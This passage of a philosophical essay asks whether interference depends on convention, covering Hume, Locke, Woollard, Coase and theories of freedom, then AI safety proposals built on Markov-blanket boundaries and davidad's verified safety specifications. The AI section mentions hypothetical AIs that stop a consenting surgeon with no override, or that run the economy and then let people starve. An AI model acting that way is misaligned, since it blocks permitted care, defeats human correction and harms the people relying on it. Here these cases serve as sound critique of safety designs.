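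If Hume is right, whether the woman interferes with her neighbour depends constitutively on convention. He adds that the convention serves a purpose only in certain conditions. If nature supplied everyone with everything they wanted, nobody would bother with property. In a shipwreck, people may grab anything that will keep them afloat, regardless of who owned it before.

The details of the convention can be fairly arbitrary. Hume tells of two groups of Greek colonists who each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower messenger threw his spear, which stuck in the city gate before the other arrived. The colonists quarrelled over which group owned the city. Hume thought the question had no answer, because the connection between a person and a thing he has only just reached or hit with a spear exists mainly in the imagination.

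### Ownership before convention

John Locke held that people can own things before they agree on any rules. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he describes a man who gathers acorns under an oak and eats them. Locke argued that the acorns were surely the man's by the time he digested them, and that they must have become his when he picked them up, because he owned his labour and had mixed it with them. If the man had needed everyone's consent first, he would have starved. Locke added that a gatherer must leave enough, and as good, for others.

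Hume objected that people only alter things by working on them, and do not literally mix their labour with them. Robert Nozick, who was sympathetic to Locke, asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice.

These objections weaken Locke's explanation more than his example. If there are plenty of acorns on the ground and a stranger snatches the ones the man has gathered, the stranger seems to interfere with him even if there is no convention about property. But this case differs from that of the woman who takes her neighbour's apple, because the man is holding the acorns and is about to eat them, while the neighbour may be asleep or abroad when the apple is taken.

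In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant distinguished holding a thing from owning it. Someone who wrests an apple from my hand wrongs me by interfering with my person. The apple is my property only if taking it would also wrong me after I have put it down and walked away. Kant disagreed with Hume, because he thought people could have a provisional claim of this kind before there was a state. But his distinction shows that the acorn example proves much less than Locke wanted. It gives the gatherer a claim to the food in his hands, but it doesn't, without further argument, justify ownership of orchards, ownership by people who are absent, or inheritance.

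### Bob's car and Victor's car

Ownership can also affect whether someone has done harm or merely allowed it. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) gives an example in which a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car stands in its path. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard says that Bob has merely allowed Victor to die if the car is Bob's, but has done him harm if it is Victor's.

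Woollard explains this by the sequence of facts that leads to the death. An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if his behaviour is a background condition. Positive facts, such as that the boulder rolled downhill, can be part of the sequence, but negative facts, such as that there was no wall in the way, are normally background conditions. Bob's driving matters to Victor's death only because it leaves the boulder's path empty. That is a negative fact, so his driving is normally a background condition too. But Woollard makes an exception for barriers that belong to the victim. If the car protecting Victor was his own, its absence is part of the sequence, and so is what Bob did to remove it.

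She applies the same idea to money. Suppose your accountant is about to donate a tenth of your income to save people in a distant village, and you stop him. Because the money is yours, you have allowed the villagers to die, but if it had been theirs, you would have done them harm.

We can test whether this depends on convention. Suppose Victor is Bob's elder brother and Bob paid for the car. In their country a car belongs to whoever bought it, but in the country next door custom gives a family's car to the eldest son. If custom settles ownership, Bob lets Victor die in the first country and kills him in the second. As with collisions on the road, the convention affects what Bob has done, but not how bad the result is for Victor.

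Woollard thinks ownership matters morally. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), she imagines that a snake has bitten Bob and that he will die unless he drives to hospital at once. She thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's. Hume's remark about shipwrecks suggests instead that rules of property lapse when lives are at stake, but even then Bob might not be permitted to take Victor's car. Woollard also counts an unclaimed object as the victim's if he is obviously using it, so Victor would have a claim to an ownerless rock he was sheltering behind.

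### What makes something belong to someone

For Woollard, a thing belongs to people if it is theirs to use because of some relationship they have to it that doesn't depend on how much they need it. If need settled the matter, a person's car or kidney would go to whoever could do most with it, and she thinks nothing would then really belong to anyone. The relationship is a moral one and is looser than legal ownership, since a car that Bob has rented or borrowed counts as his for as long as he has it. Woollard doesn't say what makes a car someone's in the first place. Her argument is meant to work with any account of property, including Hume's.

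She says much more about the body. People can't transfer their bodies to anyone else, and a living person's body belongs to that person whatever relationship others have to it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, sets out her three reasons, none of which refers to a social rule. People could not commit themselves to long projects if others might requisition their bodies at any time. Denying that their bodies are theirs also disrespects how they understand themselves. And people whose bodies were always at the service of the greater good could not choose or pursue their own ends.

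The review also describes how social expectations enter her theory. In the book, a negative fact can be part of a harmful sequence if it goes against what people normally presuppose, as when someone removes the oxygen from a room. The reviewer imagines a place where nearly everyone goes to church on Sunday and expects others to go. A man who stays at home could then count as *doing* harm if his absence leads to harm. A rule against doing harm would require him to go to church, which is the kind of demand on his body that Woollard's theory should protect him from. The reviewer is right that this does not defeat her main argument, but it is a good reason not to let local expectations decide what counts as doing harm.

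Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland tried to explain what counts as doing harm without appealing to ownership. In their simplest cases, someone does harm by setting off a physical process that carries energy to the victim, as when Sue pushes a cart downhill into Bill. If she instead removes a rock that would have stopped a moving cart, no such process runs from her to Bill, and they say she *enables* the harm. They found that people disagree about such cases and judge Sue's conduct more harshly if she knew what would happen and could easily have left the rock alone.

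Woollard replies that Bob's car and Victor's car are physically the same barrier, so energy can't explain why it matters which of them he takes. This seems right about barriers. But to explain why Sue does harm when she pushes the cart into Bill, Woollard's own theory needs only the fact that Bill's body belongs to him.

### The rancher and the farmer

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people are too quick to say who is harming whom. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he imagines a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. A fence would cost $9 a year. These are Coase's figures for the damage:

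| Steers in the herd | Crops lost each year (tons) | Loss added by the last steer (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

Suppose first that the law makes the rancher pay for the damage. A third steer then adds $3 to the damages he pays, so he keeps it only if it would earn him more than that after his other expenses. With four steers the damage would total $10, so he would do better to spend $9 on a fence.

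Now suppose the rancher doesn't have to pay for the damage. The farmer would give him up to $3 to get rid of the third steer. The rancher refuses if the steer earns him $5 and accepts if it earns $2, so he ends up with the same number of cattle as when he had to pay, and the law determines only which of them bears the cost.

The cheapest solution may even be for the farmer to stop farming. Coase supposes that a piece of land yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, so the farmer makes $2. If the cattle destroy $3 worth of the crop and the rancher has to pay for it, both men gain if the rancher instead pays the farmer, say, $2.50 to leave the land uncultivated.

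Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. Ellickson's *Of Coase & Cattle* (1986) points out that it relies on very unrealistic assumptions, above all that bargaining costs nothing. Coase acknowledged that this was unrealistic. He also argued, independently of the theorem, that stopping the rancher from harming the farmer would harm the rancher, which people overlook. Coase called the problem reciprocal, since the damage requires both the cattle and the crops.

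### The confectioner and the doctor

His best example is *Sturges v. Bridgman*, an English case of 1879. A confectioner in Wigmore Street had used two large mortars for many years, one of them for more than sixty. A doctor moved into a house that backed onto the confectioner's, and for eight years they had no trouble. Then the doctor built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the wall of the confectioner's kitchen, and found that the noise and vibration kept him from listening to his patients' chests. He sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

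The confectioner's machinery caused the doctor no harm until the doctor built the room, and the court's order interfered with a business much older than the doctor's practice. It is still natural to say that the confectioner was interfering with the doctor. Coase concludes that if we discuss the matter in terms of causation, "both parties cause the damage."

In *Bryant v. Lefever*, a man's neighbours raised the wall of their house and stacked timber on the roof. His chimneys, which had worked well for decades, began to fill his rooms with smoke. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. One of the judges said that the man had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires so near his neighbours' wall. Coase answers that the fires and the wall together caused the smoke to fill the rooms. The judge could call the man the only cause because the judge had already decided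 that the neighbours had a right to build.

Coase's argument shows that "this damage would not have happened without him" is often equally true of both people, so we can't use it to decide which of them is interfering with the other. To decide that, we have to know what each was entitled to do. A follower of Locke could accept the whole argument and still decide the chimney case by natural rights, because the argument doesn't show that no one was entitled to anything, or that entitlements are always conventional.

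The legal scholar Richard Epstein objected in 1973 that causation isn't reciprocal in the way Coase supposed. The cattle walked onto the farm and ate the crops, while the crops did nothing to the cattle. This is a real physical difference, and it also distinguishes a man who throws a punch from the man he hits. But it does not settle every dispute about land. In *Bryant v. Lefever*, nothing travelled from the neighbours' house into the man's, because their wall simply stopped the air from carrying his smoke away. Coase also mentions a Florida building that cast a shadow over the pool of the hotel next door. Even the cattle trespass only if there is a boundary for them to cross. A man who planted corn on common grazing land and complained about cows would get little sympathy.

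Ellickson went to Shasta County, in rural California, to see how ranchers and their neighbours dealt with straying cattle. The law made ranchers liable in some parts of the county and largely not in others. He found that people mostly ignored this difference and used a social norm, rather than the law, to decide who was interfering with whom. They thought that a good neighbour controls his animals and puts right any damage they do, and they enforced this through gossip and by keeping a rough count of favours.

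### Whether property restricts freedom

Interfering with people often makes them less free, so a theory of freedom might explain what interference is without settling who owns what. Nozick's theory can't do this, because it starts from rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that when other people's actions limit my options, whether my choice is voluntary depends on whether they had a right to act as they did. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and all agree about who is most desirable. They pair off in order of desirability until the last man can marry only the last woman or nobody. The other fifty people's choices limited his options, but they had a right to make those choices, so Nozick says that his choice is voluntary.

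The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote *Harm*) took Nozick to hold the same view of freedom, so that people lose freedom only when someone violates their rights. On this view, a murderer doesn't become less free when a court justly sends him to prison, which is absurd. Cohen's own example is a person with nowhere to live who pitches a tent in someone's large back garden. If the police remove him, they restrict his freedom, whatever we think of his right to be there, so private property gives owners freedom by taking it from everybody else.

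Cohen thought that libertarians were arguing in a circle. They defended private property because it protects freedom, but they could say that it took no freedom from a man barred from camping in someone else's garden only by assuming that he had no right to be there. Nozick could escape the circle by defending property on other grounds, though he would still have to explain how a justly imprisoned murderer is unfree.

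Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer define freedom without moral judgement. For Steiner, a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person makes it impossible for them to do it. A man threatened by a gunman can still refuse to hand over his wallet, but Carter and Kramer argue that the threat reduces his freedom because he can no longer keep both his wallet and his life.

On these accounts, property affects freedom only through what people will do. Whoever owns the garden, the camper is unfree to spend the night there if the police would remove him, and free to do so if nobody would. This dependence on convention is causal, and a scientist could in principle measure it without knowing what anyone deserves.

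But the physical accounts then face Coase's problem, which is that each party prevents the other from doing something. The tent stops the owner from playing croquet on that patch of lawn, and the police stop the camper from sleeping there. Steiner even argued that one person's gain in freedom is always somebody else's loss. We can use these accounts to work out exactly what each man can no longer do, but not which of them is the intruder.

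Philip Pettit's account falls between these two. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that people interfere with someone when they more or less intentionally make that person's choices worse, whether by removing options, by making them more burdensome or by manipulation. Interference needn't be wrong. A man who occupies the only telephone box to stop you from making a call interferes with you, even though he has a right to use it. So far Pettit agrees with Steiner and Cohen that interference doesn't require a violation of rights.

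But Pettit also says that "worse" requires a baseline, which the context supplies. In his example, a pharmacist refuses for no good reason to sell someone an urgently needed medicine, and in that context even an omission can be interference. If another customer had the same medicine in her bag and kept it, the sick person would still go without. That customer might be mean, but it would be odd to say that she had interfered. The obvious difference is that the way a society organises its shops and professions lets people count on pharmacists to sell medicine. Pettit gives examples of such baselines but no general rule for finding them, so his account leaves plenty of room for convention, even though it keeps morality out of the definition of interference.

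### The same seat on the train

Some of the space around a person works like property, though nobody owns it. The sociologist Erving Goffman called such areas "territories of the self". He defined personal space as the area around a person where they feel encroached upon if someone else enters, and so show displeasure or move away. This space moves with the person, and its size varies with crowding, the seating arrangement, the type of occasion and the other person's reason for approaching.

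A man boards a train and sits down next to a woman. She thinks nothing of it if the carriage is full, but if she was the only passenger, she will probably feel that he has intruded on her, although he is sitting in the same seat at the same distance. The important difference may be that he had fifty other seats to choose from in the empty carriage, which gives her reason to wonder why he chose that one. She would have the same reason in a society with no customs about trains, so the difference may not be a matter of convention.

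We can isolate the effect of convention by keeping the carriage empty and changing only the rules. Suppose the railway assigns every seat and passengers always sit in their assigned seats. If the man shows her a ticket for the seat beside hers, she may wish he would move, but she can hardly say he is intruding. The practice of assigning seats has changed whether his sitting there counts as intrusion.

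Goffman defined personal space by what people feel, and this makes it harder to say what kind of dependence is at work. If the woman's discomfort is the whole of the intrusion, convention is merely one of its causes. But feelings alone would allow too much. A passenger who feels encroached upon whenever anyone enters his carriage has no complaint against the people who get on. Whether he has one seems to depend on what passengers may reasonably expect of each other, and where strangers are only sitting near each other, custom settles most of that. (Loss of privacy raises further questions, since people can invade it from a great distance.)

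### Interference that needs no convention

If the man on the train punches the woman or ties her to the seat, he interferes with her under any rules of property and any customs about space, so tickets and crowding don't matter. Steiner, Carter and Kramer can explain why tying her up is interference by what she can no longer do, and Woollard can explain why both acts are by the fact that the body is hers. Epstein's point about direction also applies to the punch, because the blow goes from his fist to her face and no court has to draw a boundary first.

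Hume's theory of property gives some support to the idea that interference with the body doesn't depend on convention. In his theory, people adopt the convention of property to make their possessions as secure as their bodies already are, so that convention can't be what makes an attack on someone's body an intrusion. Hume left bodies out because he thought nobody could benefit by taking another person's bodily advantages. Transplant surgery has since made it possible to benefit by taking a kidney. But a surgeon who took one from an unwilling patient would interfere with her as clearly as someone who punched her, and we can see this without a new convention about kidneys.

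Slavery is the hardest historical test of whether interference with a person's body depends on convention. The law in many societies treated enslaved people as property, and owners expected one another to respect that. An owner who beat a slave was still interfering with someone, because the slave was in pain, could not get away and wanted the beating to stop, none of which depended on the law. If ownership of bodies were conventional, as ownership of apples is, the owner would have been using his own property and interfering with nobody. A visitor from a country without slavery who called the beating an assault would not have misunderstood anything.

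The core does not include every touch. Woollard notes that people may speak to each other even though this makes their eardrums vibrate, and that passengers on a full train have to put up with elbows. Customs help to settle which small contacts people must tolerate and which gestures count as an invitation. A handshake, for example, differs little physically from a stranger taking hold of someone's hand. Physical accounts of freedom are little help with light touches, since a man who strokes a sleeping stranger's hair does not prevent her from doing anything. Explaining why this is wrong requires either a custom about touching or a moral claim like Woollard's that her body is hers. The moral claim seems the better explanation, because she would have a complaint even in a place where men did this all the time. The core is therefore free of convention, but it rests partly on a moral claim rather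 than entirely on natural facts.

The idea of interference also assumes that people have separate bodies. Elselijn Kingma and Woollard argue that a pregnant woman who drinks alcohol does not harm the fetus in the standard way, because the alcohol reaches it only through her own body, which is keeping it alive. Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, reply that such harm may still be wrongful, even if it is less bad than harming someone who doesn't depend on her. Another contributor to the discussion cites thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, and doubts that anyone would describe taking it as merely contaminating a barrier. Both sides accept that the woman's body belongs to her, but they disagree about what follows when someone else is living inside it, and no convention about property or personal space would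 settle that disagreement.

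## Defining interference by physical boundaries

A punch interferes with someone under any rules of property, and an observer could describe it without mentioning rules. Some AI safety researchers hope to build a general definition of interference from cases like this. A person is a physical system with an inside, an outside and a boundary between them. Interfering with people might then mean affecting their insides by a route that bypasses their senses and choices. If so, interference would be a natural fact, and an AI system could detect it without first learning anyone's customs.

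### A cell and its membrane

The main tool is the Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about probabilities. A boundary is a Markov blanket if, once we know its state, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write this as

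*p*(*s*, *z* | *b*) = *p*(*s* | *b*) *p*(*z* | *b*)

where *z* is the state of the inside, *b* the state of the boundary and *s* the state of everything else.

A hypothetical bacterium has receptors in its membrane that detect acid in the surrounding water. When the receptors fire, the cell usually makes a protective protein. The table gives invented probabilities that the cell makes the protein a moment later.

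| Receptors | Water | Intact membrane | Punctured membrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | Acid | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Firing | Not acid | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Quiet | Acid | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Quiet | Not acid | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Acid makes the protein more likely in both cells. In the intact cell it acts only through the receptors, so anyone who knows what the receptors are doing learns nothing more about the protein by testing the water. In the punctured cell acid also leaks straight in, so the membrane is no longer a Markov blanket.

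### Critch's directed boundaries

The equation treats inside and outside alike. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adds a direction by dividing the world into four parts:

- *V*, the viscera, or inside
- *P*, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls, such as receptors or eyes
- *A*, the active boundary, which the viscera mostly control, such as a bacterium's flagella or a person's hands
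- *E*, the environment

With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the viscera only through *P*, and the viscera affect the environment only through *A*. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

infiltration = *I*(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

exfiltration = *I*(*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

*I* stands for mutual information. Infiltration is the number of bits of information the environment now carries about the system's inside and actions a moment later, beyond what we could learn from the system's present state. Critch then combines the results over time, for example by averaging them. Suppose the bacterium's receptors are quiet and the water is equally likely to be acid or not. With the figures above, the water carries 0 bits about the protein in the intact cell and roughly 0.21 bits in the punctured one.

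*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. Critch's own account adds that a living system follows a decision rule, which determines what the system does next from only *V*, *A* and *P*. These decisions tend to maintain the boundary. If anything infiltrates the boundary, the rule no longer perfectly predicts what the system will do.

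### What davidad hopes to gain

David Dalrymple, a British-funded researcher who goes by "davidad", wants to use boundaries in a safety requirement for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the kind of system he has in mind, with a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both. The paper ranks possible specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every situation. Nobody knows how to write level 7. Even "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise, partly because people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

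Boundaries might allow a much shorter specification. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects davidad's statements, including his deontic sufficiency hypothesis. The hypothesis is that keeping every feature on some list near zero would make human extinction and similar catastrophes very unlikely, and that people can understand those features. Violations of people's boundaries would make up much of the list. He wrote that defending boundaries is "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as loading human values into a machine.

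Davidad doesn't expect boundaries to cover everything. An AI that protected only boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he also agrees that a specification would need separate clauses for things like clean air and water. This makes sense if boundaries define interference rather than harm, since cancer harms people without anybody interfering with them.

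### Whether every observer would find the same boundaries

People often say that someone who yelled at them "crossed my boundaries". *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone* argues that such boundaries differ from membranes because they depend on what a person prefers or demands, whereas a membrane exists whether or not anyone cares about it. The post's defenders claim that membranes are universal, in the sense that all observers can find them, though they put a question mark after "all".

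Critch argues that very different creatures could agree about whether something had crossed a boundary, because mutual information and causation don't depend on anyone's tastes. He speculates that colonies of living things therefore tend to develop rules for respecting boundaries, which he calls "non-arbitrary coordination norms". A convention in Lewis's sense needs an alternative that people would also want to follow if others followed it. If respect for boundaries has no such alternative, it is closer to Hume's rules of justice, which people create but could hardly do without.

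Even if all observers can measure the leak across a given line, they still have to choose the line. Cells, organs, people, families and countries all have boundaries, and *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that even a rock has reasonably clear ones, which generally last longer than those of living things. Beck and Ramstead warn that finding a blanket shows only that a system could be divided there, "and nothing else". davidad wants to protect the boundaries of beings that matter morally, above all humans, which is a reasonable choice but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

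The line may also depend on the observer's model. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that researchers often confuse Markov blankets used as tools for inference with physical boundaries in the world. Scott Garrabrant admires Critch's account but doubts that every boundary can be divided into active and passive parts, because both sides, or neither, may control some of it. Critch suggests assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more. This rule always gives an answer, but it may classify two very similar features differently.

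The claim of universality is strongest for a single organism with a skin or membrane, because the boundary will be in roughly the same place in nearly any useful model.

### The surgeon and the attacker

If every infiltration of a boundary is a violation, a surgeon who cuts into someone's abdomen commits one just as a mugger making the same cut does. davidad raises this case himself, and worries that an overzealous AI would stop the surgeon and leave the patient with no way to overrule it. He thinks what is missing is a "boundary protocol", a procedure by which people can open their own boundaries. He hopes Critch can supply one, and says he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

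Critch gives an informal example in which two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Something crosses each boundary, but Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary if Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working and that rule leads Bailey to open up. The same distinction separates the surgeon, who acts on the patient's decision, from the mugger, who overrides the victim's.

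This seems the right way to distinguish them, but patients under anaesthetic aren't deciding anything when the surgeon cuts. A protocol would have to treat their earlier decision as still in force and specify what it covers, such as whether agreeing to lose an appendix also allows the surgeon to remove a tumour found beside it. An unconscious accident victim has made no decision, but most people think the surgeon may still operate.

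Defining interference by physical boundaries leaves out consent. A patient's willingness to have an operation is a state of mind and needn't depend on convention, but the signs that communicate it, such as a signature, a nod or a rolled-up sleeve, usually do. An AI that had to respect consent would therefore have to learn some customs.

In the comments on the compilation, one critic adds that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right even though it would have violated his boundary. This is an objection to forbidding every violation, but not to the definition of interference, because interference can be justified. The compilation's author considers minimising the total number of violations instead, but dislikes how close this comes to utilitarianism.

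### Speech, sunlight and poison

Sunlight and speech affect people constantly, but they need not infiltrate anything, because they reach the brain through the eyes and ears, which belong to the passive boundary. This is true however much a remark changes someone's mind.

But lies and threats also come in through the ears. davidad thinks ordinary speech does not violate a boundary, but a noise that damages the body, or a stimulus far outside the normal range, would. He accepts that persuasion is a weak point, because some advertising is within the normal range and already bad for people. His answer also makes violations depend on social practice if "normal" means what people usually encounter. The same manipulative advertisement could then violate a boundary in a village where such advertisements are rare, but not in a city full of them. A better formalism might avoid this by describing what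 a lie does to the listener's beliefs instead of how unusual the lie is.

Poison raises a different problem. A commenter on davidad's interview asks how much of a toxin someone may give another person before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in one's breath is acceptable. Counting bits of information doesn't help, because bits don't measure how bad the effects are. Whether an assassin has injected someone with cyanide is a yes-or-no fact, worth at most one bit, while fine pollen in her lungs may carry more information about how her breathing will vary over the day.

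The measure can even miss an attack. Suppose a jailer keeps a prisoner on a sedative drip whose rate never changes. Knowing a constant rate doesn't improve predictions of the prisoner's state, so the drip contributes nothing to infiltration. We could fix this by asking what would happen to the prisoner if someone turned off the drip. Pearl's theory of causation can express that question, and the answer doesn't depend on convention. But we would still need an account of harm to say why the sedative matters more than the pollen.

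### Ending a service people depend on

Another objection from the comments on the compilation is that an AI could cause everyone to starve without anything crossing anybody's boundary. It could come to run the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run things themselves, and then stop maintaining the machines that keep them alive.

The compilation's reply is that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, because people make plans around a promise and it becomes partly theirs. That may be a good account of promising, but it no longer defines interference by physical structure. No measurement at the skin could distinguish a broken promise from a service that was always going to end that day. Hume thought the duty to keep promises was as much a product of convention as property was.

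The reply also fails if the AI never promised anything. The AI might still have a duty to people it had made dependent, but then what's missing is a moral claim rather than a custom. davidad takes a simpler approach, which doesn't count withholding a benefit as a boundary violation and adds a separate requirement for essentials such as food and water. On his approach, the shutdown may be a catastrophic harm without being interference, which is a good reason not to rely only on a ban on interference.

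### An empty house

Suppose a burglar takes a family's jewellery while they are on holiday. He touches nobody, so he violates no boundary under a definition based on skin. But Critch's examples of boundaries include the fence around a family's yard. If the household is a living system and its walls are its boundary, the burglar has crossed that boundary.

A burglar who steals jewellery from a house crosses its physical boundary, but so does the owner when she comes home, and so does a bailiff with a court order. To distinguish the burglar from the others, we need to know who may enter and who owns the jewellery, and if Hume is right that property depends on convention, we can't know this without a convention.

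The membranes post tries to separate real boundaries from mere lines on a map by asking whether anything actively maintains them. This test gives a worse result for the absent family, because armed squatters who defend the house would have a membrane, while the family, hundreds of miles away, would not.

A commenter on davidad's interview accepts that the boundaries of property and towns start from culture, law and custom, and thinks this could help developers build systems that respect the boundaries the law already protects. The commenter also suggests that researchers concerned only with preserving life might not need such boundaries. Critch, replying to the membranes post, says that social norms are often about when and how to cross a boundary, and when not to. This applies to the house, where people can find the wall without knowing the local rules but need those rules to tell a burglar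 from a guest.

### Boundaries that move and leak

All this assumes that an AI could locate people's boundaries. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's objection that if a grasshopper may jump left or right, no fixed set of places will always contain the grasshopper and nothing else. John Wentworth replied that a Markov blanket can consist of any suitable variables, including ones not tied to fixed places, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface wherever it is. Demski conceded that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption, but he worried that such variables might lose the connection to causes that Critch needs to tell perception from action.

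Beck and Ramstead have since made some progress with moving boundaries. Their algorithm labels each small part of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it, and lets the labels change over time. It correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a simulated cell. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, gives every point in space a value from 0 to 1 for how well its surroundings separate inside from outside, rather than assuming that a boundary is either present or absent. This suits bodies with leaky boundaries better, but anyone using it to define a violation would have to decide how much separation is enough.

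The programme that davidad set up at ARIA, a British government research agency, has changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools for assurance and their use in cybersecurity, and davidad is becoming a technical adviser. The change leaves it unclear who will develop the missing protocols, but it is not evidence that the boundaries approach failed.

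*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) illustrates how much work remains. Its program looks for agents in unlabelled data from a simple simulation. It groups variables that share information, checks whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing for a small leak, and tries again with fewer groups if the check fails. The program soon merged agents that interacted, for instance by sharing resources, as well as separate agents that all behaved identically. The method can't yet find agents in real-world data. If a later version still merged agents that interact closely, it might treat a couple who share a home as a single system and so find no boundary that one of them crosses by hitting the other.

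## Insult, loss of privacy and damage to valued objects

In 1992 President George H. W. Bush held up two fingers from his car to protesting farmers in Canberra, with the back of his hand towards them. He seems to have meant V for victory, but in Australia the gesture is obscene when the hand faces that way. It involved no physical contact, and someone who knew only the physical facts could not tell that it was rude.

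A different gesture could have conveyed the same insult, so the rule that gives this one its meaning is a convention in Lewis's sense. The rule is also part of what makes the gesture rude, because without it Bush would only have raised his hand. Legal philosophers use the term "expressive harm" for harm that comes from the attitude an act expresses. Bush's mistake shows that a gesture can mean contempt even when the person making it feels none. People can also despise a colleague for years without showing it, and conventions of insult give them a way to show it. The setting affects how much an insult expresses. Baker notes that swearing at a neighbour in the street means something different from a student swearing at a professor during a formal Cambridge dinner.

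Convention therefore makes the gesture an insult, but it may not make being insulted a harm. Baker's examples of conventional harms are useful because each combines someone's distress, the burden of putting things right and the wrong of the act itself.

### The scratch, the stripe and the photograph

Suppose someone drags a coin along another person's new Rolls-Royce. The scratch is too shallow to cause rust, and the car drives as well as before. Baker thinks the owner minds only because he has grown up among people who admire perfect paintwork. If nobody cared about scratches, he wouldn't be distressed or pay for repairs. But someone would still have marked his car without asking. That wrong depends on the separate convention that makes the car his, and Baker agrees that it doesn't depend on the owner's taste.

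Baker wavers about whether the scratch harms the owner. He calls it a harm in a conventional sense, then says a minor scratch seems only to offend, and later says the owner suffers harm to the extent that he has to pay for repairs. This last answer is the most plausible. Even an owner who liked scratches could lose money when he sold the car, if buyers disliked them. Custom shapes buyers' tastes, which lead to the loss, much as the rule of the road can lead to a crash.

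In Baker's second example, a private collector owns the *Mona Lisa* and paints a yellow stripe across it. He violates nobody's property rights, and nobody else has to pay for a restorer. Art lovers would be distressed, but not if they thought the stripe improved the picture. People do disagree about whether a change improves a painting. In 1565 the Church had a painter cover naked figures in Michelangelo's *Last Judgment*. Its officials considered this a correction, but many people now consider it damage.

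If the collector wrongs anyone, it is probably only because people regard some objects as a common inheritance that even an owner must look after. Someone who thinks the painting's beauty doesn't depend on custom could still say that later visitors lose something, whether or not they know it. Baker contrasts the stripe with the destruction of a remote community's only supply of food and water, which would harm people regardless of what they admired.

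The third example is a man who films up a woman's skirt and posts the pictures online. Baker points out that she probably wouldn't complain about a picture of her face, and that people who are used to nudity might not care about either. Without the norm that some parts of the body are private, she would not feel ashamed or have to pay a lawyer to get the pictures removed or explain them to an employer. The wrong is harder to separate from the norm. If people treated every part of the body as they now treat faces, photographing her would usually be no worse than photographing a face in a crowd. But if she had asked the man not to photograph her, he would still have ignored her wishes about her own body.

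The legal scholar Ruth Gavison defined perfect privacy as a condition in which nobody has any information about a person, pays attention to them or has physical access to them. By this definition, people lose some privacy whenever a passer-by glances at them. An observer could establish that loss without knowing any customs, but would need to know more to say which losses matter.

### Feinberg on offence

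Feinberg did not count most passing distress as harm. He thought that people typically have no interest, in the sense of a lasting stake, in avoiding unpleasant states such as disgust and embarrassment. Even an intense desire may not amount to an interest. A devoted Yankees fan badly wants the team to win, but a defeat doesn't normally harm her.

Feinberg proposed a separate offence principle in *Offense to Others* (1985). It holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal law if the law would probably prevent serious offence to other people and is probably necessary to prevent it. Some of his examples take place on a bus, where passengers can't easily get away from a couple having sex in the next seat. He argued that forcing such an experience on passengers violates their autonomy, even if it does them no lasting damage.

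Feinberg wanted his principles to be correct for every society, which was meant to distinguish his view from that of the judge Patrick Devlin, who thought a society may use the criminal law to protect its shared morality. Baker objects that Feinberg's offence principle relies on existing custom just as Devlin's view does. A modern bikini would have shocked people on a beach a century ago, and two men kissing still causes outrage in some places and goes unnoticed in others. Baker can find nothing bad about public nudity apart from what people have learned to feel about it.

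Feinberg has a partial answer. He weighed the seriousness of an offence, including how easily people could avoid it, against the value of the conduct that caused it. This method can protect a kissing couple even where most people find them disgusting. But the disgust still counts against the couple, and there is more of it in a more prejudiced society, so Baker is right that custom influences the result.

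Feinberg's own explanation of why the couple wrong nobody is less convincing. He appeals to deep agreement in modern societies about tolerating diversity, which seems to imply that the couple would wrong onlookers in a society without that agreement. He could say that the onlookers, not the couple, ought to change.

### Humiliation in any society

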